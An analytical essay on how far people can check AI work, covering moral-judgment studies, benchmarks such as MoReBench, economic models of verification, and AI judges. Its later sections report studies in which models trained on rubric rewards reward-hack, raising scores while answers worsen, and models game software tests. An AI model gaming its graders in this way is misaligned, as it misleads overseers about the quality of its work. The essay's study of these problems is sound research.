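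Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports one such division in a smaller survey, where about 60% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. The version they were asked about holds that using one person's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. If the question has a single right answer, at least about 40% of these philosophers got it wrong. Philosophers discuss the doctrine because it is controversial, so this figure can't be generalized to ethics as a whole.

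Disagreement among experts matters more because each expert's own view can be unsteady. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. A later study tested whether the effect could be removed. Its participants all had graduate degrees, 497 in philosophy and 921 in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and was told to consider other versions of each case.

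Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, flipping a switch diverts it onto a track where it kills one person instead. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as morally equal when they read the switch case first, compared with 56% when they read it second. For all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. This comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be chance, but there was no evidence that expertise made them less sensitive to the order.

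The wording of a case had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people unless someone acted. The safe program would save 200 of them for certain, and the risky one had a one in four chance of saving everyone. 32% of philosophers chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. If one program is the better choice, philosophers picked it at most 56% of the time on average across the two wordings, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

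Some of this may be less irrational than it seems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against one proposed explanation, that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". If that were the reason, they point out, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case people read as on the first, and it didn't. A better objection is that the experiment tested quick answers. Even when told to reflect, the typical participant spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case, and a philosopher who writes a book on the subject may well reach a more stable view. But people reviewing an AI system's answers are unlikely to have that much time.

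These experiments also show how much people can learn without knowing the right answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman only had to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdicts changed. They could do this without deciding whether pushing the hiker is wrong.

### What people's approval measures

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a model's moral advice with a professional's in a 2025 study. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgments slightly above other people's. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, written either by GPT-4o or by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah for his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful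 than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

The raters could compare the advice only with their own opinions, so a high rating for correctness means they found the advice convincing. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks it wrong to assume that casual readers are more reliable than a columnist who has thought about a question at length. A reader might dislike an answer because it is right, for example if following it would be too demanding.

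Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with two of these problems. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less, and added more qualified raters. The raters included seventeen academics and clergy, along with business students and people recruited online. Overall, they found Appiah's advice and the model's about equally useful. When forced to choose, they preferred the model's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

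Better raters make the result more informative, but they are still giving opinions, and things other than the quality of the advice can easily affect those opinions. In a further experiment, people preferred Appiah's advice 53.2% of the time when they knew who had written it and 46.3% of the time when they didn't.

GDPval's graders were also giving opinions when they judged a sales forecast, but a forecast can later be compared with actual sales. If a developer trained a model on ratings of moral advice and the model learned to be persuasive instead of wise, later events might never reveal the mistake.

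### Grading the reasoning and not the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons, because there is no agreed answer to check its verdict against. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, and in others it must act by itself. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway.

Fifty-three people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each case. The criteria cover whether a response identifies and weighs the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps the person act, and avoids illegal or harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to a good answer) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed every rubric.

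People can apply these criteria fairly consistently. Two experts who separately judged whether responses met them agreed with a kappa of 0.75. An AI judge agreed with the experts less closely than they agreed with each other, but it applied the criteria to about 300 responses for $1.91, or less than a cent each, not counting the cost of writing the rubric.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a success for a benchmark meant to respect moral disagreement, but it also means that nobody can use the score to decide which conclusion to act on. If one of the two conclusions is badly wrong, a good argument for it still scores about the same.

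The 14 models tested, all from 2025, satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or programming. A model that does well on work people can check easily may therefore reason poorly about ethics, at least by this measure.

The measure has its own biases. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families. *MoReBench* suggests that smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives the judge more to credit. After an adjustment for length, the largest model led in four of the five families. Anthropic's Claude models scored poorly on helping the person act because they often recommended a "nuanced compromise" rather than a concrete step. But whether an adviser should push someone towards a particular choice is itself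 a moral question, and the rubric favours advisers who do.

A developer could reasonably count identifying the relevant considerations as checkable work, but would be wrong to count the whole judgment as checkable just because its reasoning scores well.

### Can reflection test a moral claim?

Some philosophers would say that this gives up too soon on checking the verdict. People can test a moral claim against their other beliefs, as in the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Someone starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until everything fits. For example, a person who thinks that only survival should decide who gets an organ might discover that this rule would put most old people last. They then have to accept that result or change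 the rule.

This method can find real errors, because two contradictory claims can't both be true. Disagreement doesn't prove that moral questions have no answers, since scientists also disagree about questions that have answers. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) challenges the argument that controversy alone should make people doubt their own moral views. According to *Epistemology Moral* (2014), some philosophers go further and hold that people can recognize that causing pain is bad much as they recognize the colour red. On this view, people who reflect on moral questions have evidence to use and aren't just making their opinions consistent.

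If this is right, ethical judgment resembles conceptual research. Checking it is slow and uncertain but possible, and AI systems might speed it up by finding contradictions that people miss. Checking would still take longer than a one-week cut-off allows. Nobody could say whether it met a cut-off for reliability either, because measuring how often reflection gives the right answer would require contested questions whose answers were already known.

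A more serious problem is that reflection may lead careful people to different conclusions. Schuster and Kilov define reasonable moral disagreement as disagreement between outlooks that are each coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, so both outlooks would pass a test of coherence.

People can also make their beliefs consistent by changing the wrong one. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the dilemmas in one order, but only 46% did after reading them in the other. They seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order. The second study didn't reproduce that result, though it found a similar shift for another principle, so the evidence is mixed. An AI system trained to make its principles match its verdicts could easily learn to change the wrong belief too.

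### Can a fair procedure be the check?

Another answer is that people don't need to find the correct verdict if they can agree on a fair way to decide. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. A passenger defers to a pilot because the pilot probably knows better. A voter who thinks the winner's policies are wrong still accepts a lost election because the procedure was legitimate.

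For the organ waiting list, the public could debate whether substance abuse should be a factor and then vote on it in a referendum. Officials can check whether everyone had a vote and whether the votes were counted correctly. A referendum is expensive, but one decision could govern thousands of patients, and checking whether an AI system had followed the resulting rule might be cheap. On this view, much contested public work could become checkable after the public has gone through the slow process of deciding on a rule.

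Ordinary approval training is not such a procedure. Schuster and Kilov argue that the many people whose moral judgments are used to train a system neither deliberate together nor know what policy their answers will produce. Schuster and Kilov reach the same conclusion about RLHF and about constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. A developer who wanted to rely on legitimacy would therefore have to organize a process much closer to a public decision than to a survey.

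The result also depends on whose agreement counts. A developer can find out what people actually agree to by asking them, but a majority may agree to treat a minority badly. A standard based on what everyone affected would accept if they were informed and impartial protects the minority better, but nobody can observe that agreement. Reviewers would have to judge what these hypothetical people would accept, and they could disagree about that as much as about the original question.

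Snoswell and colleagues propose a more modest standard for AI systems. A system should reach verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 evaluations they reviewed tested whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. Reviewers could probably apply this standard quickly to clear cases but would argue about where the range ends. A developer using it could reward a system for explaining the organ dilemma well and avoiding outrageous answers, and let people choose among the remaining answers.

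## Whether the checkable share grows or shrinks as AI improves

A developer who adopts the proposed rule would have to follow it for years, so it matters how much work people will be able to check later as well as now. Better AI could reduce that amount by taking over the routine work from which people learn to judge quality. It could also increase the amount by doing much of the checking itself.

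### A model in which checking falls behind

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI will do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Their model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but checking depends on people and time. Feedback may take milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. A long delay is a burden even if the review takes an hour, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the result is known. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

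A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the task when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for a check. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

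The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Neither share accounts for how often experts judge the work correctly.

Catalini and colleagues also define a "verifiable share", which is easy to confuse with the checkable share. They formally define it as the fraction of all tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, but when they discuss risk, they use the term for the fraction of AI's work that people can afford to check. The two fractions can move in opposite directions. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, and people can always afford to check the same 50.

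| | Early | Later | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cheap to automate | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, affordable to check | 18 | 44 | 50 |
| Verifiable share, as a fraction of all tasks | 18% | 44% | 50% |
| Verifiable share, as a fraction of AI's work | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Measurability gap, in percentage points | −30 | 30 | 50 |
| Checkable share of all work | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fraction of AI's work that people can check falls from 90% to 50%, although their ability to check work and the checkable share of all work stay the same. The proposed rule still restricts the developer more over time. At first it excludes only two tasks that AI could do, and by the end it excludes 50.

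Catalini and colleagues also write that the verifiable share will approach zero as AI work outgrows the hours people have to oversee it. That doesn't follow from their formula, in which the share levels off at 50% in this example. The claim is about total capacity for oversight, the limit that the software company's reviewers reached.

The checkable share itself shrinks only if checking becomes more expensive. In the model, this happens because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over that work and nothing replaces the practice, experience declines. In the simplest version, halving the time spent on practice eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of every check. A firm that could afford to check work with a feedback delay of up to 12 months could then afford to check only work with a delay of up to six months.

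That result assumes wages stay the same. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. Their formula then gives the opposite result, because a less experienced reviewer is slower but so much cheaper that the check costs less. Whether lost practice would shrink the checkable share therefore depends on how wages respond, which the model doesn't determine.

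The quantities in the core model don't come from data, and its graphs use illustrative values. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account but doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. The model also includes ways to prevent the decline, such as practice in simulations, tools that reveal results sooner, and liability laws that give firms a reason to spend more on checks.

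### Why a worker may not bother to check

Work that a firm could afford to check may still go unchecked if the person responsible gains too little from checking it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI. Workers who delegate choose how much effort to put into checking, and redo the task by hand if they find an error.

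In their main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and failure costs them 6 and 12. For a worker of medium efficiency (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), doing the task by hand costs 2.5. Checking costs as much as the effort put into it, and the AI system is free. The employer bears 30% of the worker's costs. If the AI system has made an error,

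chance of catching it = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × skill × effort)

Skill here means skill at checking, which Huang and colleagues call verification reliability. Even a worker with a skill of 1 who makes the maximum effort catches only two thirds of the errors.

Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success. That improvement is worth 14 to the worker, and redoing the task costs 2.5, so each error caught is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI system is wrong 35% of the time, so

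worker's gain from checking = 0.35 × 8 × chance of catching an error − effort

The first small amount of effort brings in 5.6 × skill for every 1 spent on it, so checking is not worth starting if the worker's skill is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18. A worker with a skill of 1 does best with an effort of about 0.68.

| Worker's choice | Chance of a correct result | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
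|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking (skill below 0.18) | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks a little (skill 0.25, effort 0.37) | 69% | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| Delegates and checks carefully (skill 1, effort 0.68) | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

A worker who is unskilled at checking gains 1.10 by delegating, while the employer loses 1.85. This leaves the employer's payoff below 6.4, the level at which Huang and colleagues count a worker as qualified. The loss occurs even though the worker makes no mistake and judges the AI system correctly. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, so the worker saves effort at the employer's expense. A little checking isn't enough to fix this. The employer does better than before only if the worker's skill is above about 0.37.

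A more accurate AI system can leave an employer worse off. A faster worker, with an efficiency of 0.8 and no skill at checking, gets a payoff of 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating, so the worker doesn't delegate. If the system's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8 and the worker switches. The employer's payoff then falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the system is still less accurate than the worker.

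An employer who can see how much effort a worker puts into checking could pay for that effort. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the medium-efficiency worker starts checking at a skill of 0.14 instead of 0.18.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible. They also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI system matched them in 14. With access to the system's output, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time. This fits the pattern of faster but less accurate work, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

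### Using AI to make more work checkable

In both models, people do most of the checking. This is partly a matter of definition for Catalini and colleagues, who count any check a machine can carry out, such as a software test, as part of doing the work. The case for growth in the checkable share is that AI could turn many more human judgments into checks a machine can carry out.

One method is to use a rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and doesn't have to decide whether the answer is good overall. For a patient with chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for not guessing at a diagnosis and 2 for asking when the pain began. An answer that advises the call and asks when the pain began, but guesses at a diagnosis, scores 7 out of 10.

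*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way beat strong baselines on questions scored with rubrics and on multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice results are more convincing because they don't depend on a rubric or a judge. But a model can get better at choosing the right option without getting better at advising a patient. A later survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that based rewards on definite answers where they existed and on rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

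Rubrics still take experts' time to write. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), models wrote their own for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that comes with criteria written by physicians. When used as training rewards, the models' rubrics did about as well as the physicians' for two of the three models tested, and better than an AI judge's single overall verdict for all three. If this holds in other fields, preparing a check could become far cheaper, and rubrics would be worth using even for tasks that a firm does only once.

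Another method is to split a long job into steps and check each one. Suppose a report takes ten steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of going wrong. All ten will be right only 35% of the time. If the checks catch nine in ten errors and someone corrects them, the figure rises to 90%.

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, built a system that decides which steps in a chain of AI tasks to check. They inserted errors into such chains and found that those in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Later steps often repaired errors in the middle. Checking the steps that mattered most raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking.

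A single check raised the cost of producing an output by as much as 53 times, but AI output is so cheap that this may be acceptable. A GDPval deliverable from GPT-5 cost 76 cents, and a 53-fold increase would bring that to about $40, less than half the cost of an expert's review.

Most of the benchmarks Ro and colleagues describe involve mathematics, code or following instructions, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a business plan. Their system also needs example jobs with known correct results to learn where errors matter in a new field, and these would be hard to get for business plans. A plan can also be unsound as a whole even if each step is sound, for example if one part assumes high prices and another assumes that the firm will undercut its rivals.

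### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how rubric training can go wrong in medicine. It describes a model trained on medical rubrics with a strong AI judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

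The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the likely explanation is what the rubric left out. The trained model had learned to include the items the rubric listed, but its answers could become less precise, less relevant or longer than necessary. A more careful judge wouldn't solve this, because the answers did contain those items.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar effect in clinical consultations. After training, the answers scored five points higher for including what they were supposed to, but their appropriateness score fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. When two AI judges from different companies compared the answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers about two thirds of the time and the other nearly always did.

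In this case the judge was also part of the problem. Among the physicians' criteria that answers failed according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an outside model, a judge from the same model family as the judge that gave the rewards passed about a quarter before training and nearly half after. As with software tests that models learn to game, training had made the check less reliable.

These findings against rubric training also rely on AI judges rather than doctors, and a judge without a rubric may be biased in other ways, such as toward short answers. But people noticed the same problem with rubrics when grading work for the Remote Labor Index. The medical results are therefore a good reason not to treat a higher rubric score as proof of better work, though they don't show how often rubric training does harm.

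### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

An AI judge with the same knowledge gaps as the system it grades will miss the errors those gaps cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text by another GPT model because neither recognizes the error in it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this kind of effect by using one model's answers to grade another's, so a wrong answer was marked correct when both models gave it. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

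Catalini and colleagues build this worry into their model. When firms use AI to check AI, the measured cost of checking falls and more work seems verifiable, but the systems drift away from what people want much faster. They assume this penalty is large rather than estimating it. Other researchers have taken a first step toward an estimate by measuring how much judges' errors overlap.

A developer might try to solve the problem with a panel of different judges. How much that helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a standard formula gives

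effective number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. If that pattern continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a second judge will be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

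*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a worse result for nine leading models from seven families. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the nine were worth about two independent judges. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous questions, since Kohli compared the models with 100 human answers to each question, and people also disagree about such sentences.

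Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialized grading models that are cheaper and faster than language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, even at higher reasoning settings. The cause is uncertain, and in some cases the human raters disagreed. But a firm that bought the cheaper judge for a second opinion would have received nearly the same opinion.

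Correlated errors make agreement among AI judges much weaker evidence than it looks, but they are no reason to give up on AI judges, because human reviewers share blind spots too.

### Telling a cheaper check from a cheaper proxy

An AI judge widens the checkable share only if its verdicts still match the ground truth after models have trained on them. Otherwise the developer has only found a cheaper proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the difference with a simple equation:

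judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be a preference for long answers, flattery, or answers that include a claim to be correct. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Comparing the score with a second measure can help show whether the answers are improving. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers graded a model's answers every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from another family. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, the two scores still rise and fall together. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's flaws. But the researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. If both judges have the same bias,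 both scores can rise while the answers get worse.

Someone eventually has to use the expensive check, but not on every piece of work. Suppose an AI judge that costs almost nothing approves 4,000 reports, and experts review a random 200 of them at GDPval's price of $86 each. If about 10% of the approved reports are faulty, the sample will measure that rate to within about four percentage points. The audit costs $17,200, or $4.30 per approved report, which lowers the checking ratio from 0.24 to about 0.01. If the fault rate is acceptable, work that was too expensive to check becomes checkable.

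This works only if the experts are reliable, and GDPval's experts often disagreed with each other. The experts would also have to repeat the audit as training continued, because a judge that was accurate on earlier reports may be easy to fool with reports from a model that has since trained on its verdicts.

An audit like this is possible only where someone can eventually find out whether the work was good. An AI judge could score a thousand plans for buying rival companies in an afternoon, and its scores might be consistent, but the firm would have to buy some of the companies and wait several years to learn whether the scores were accurate.
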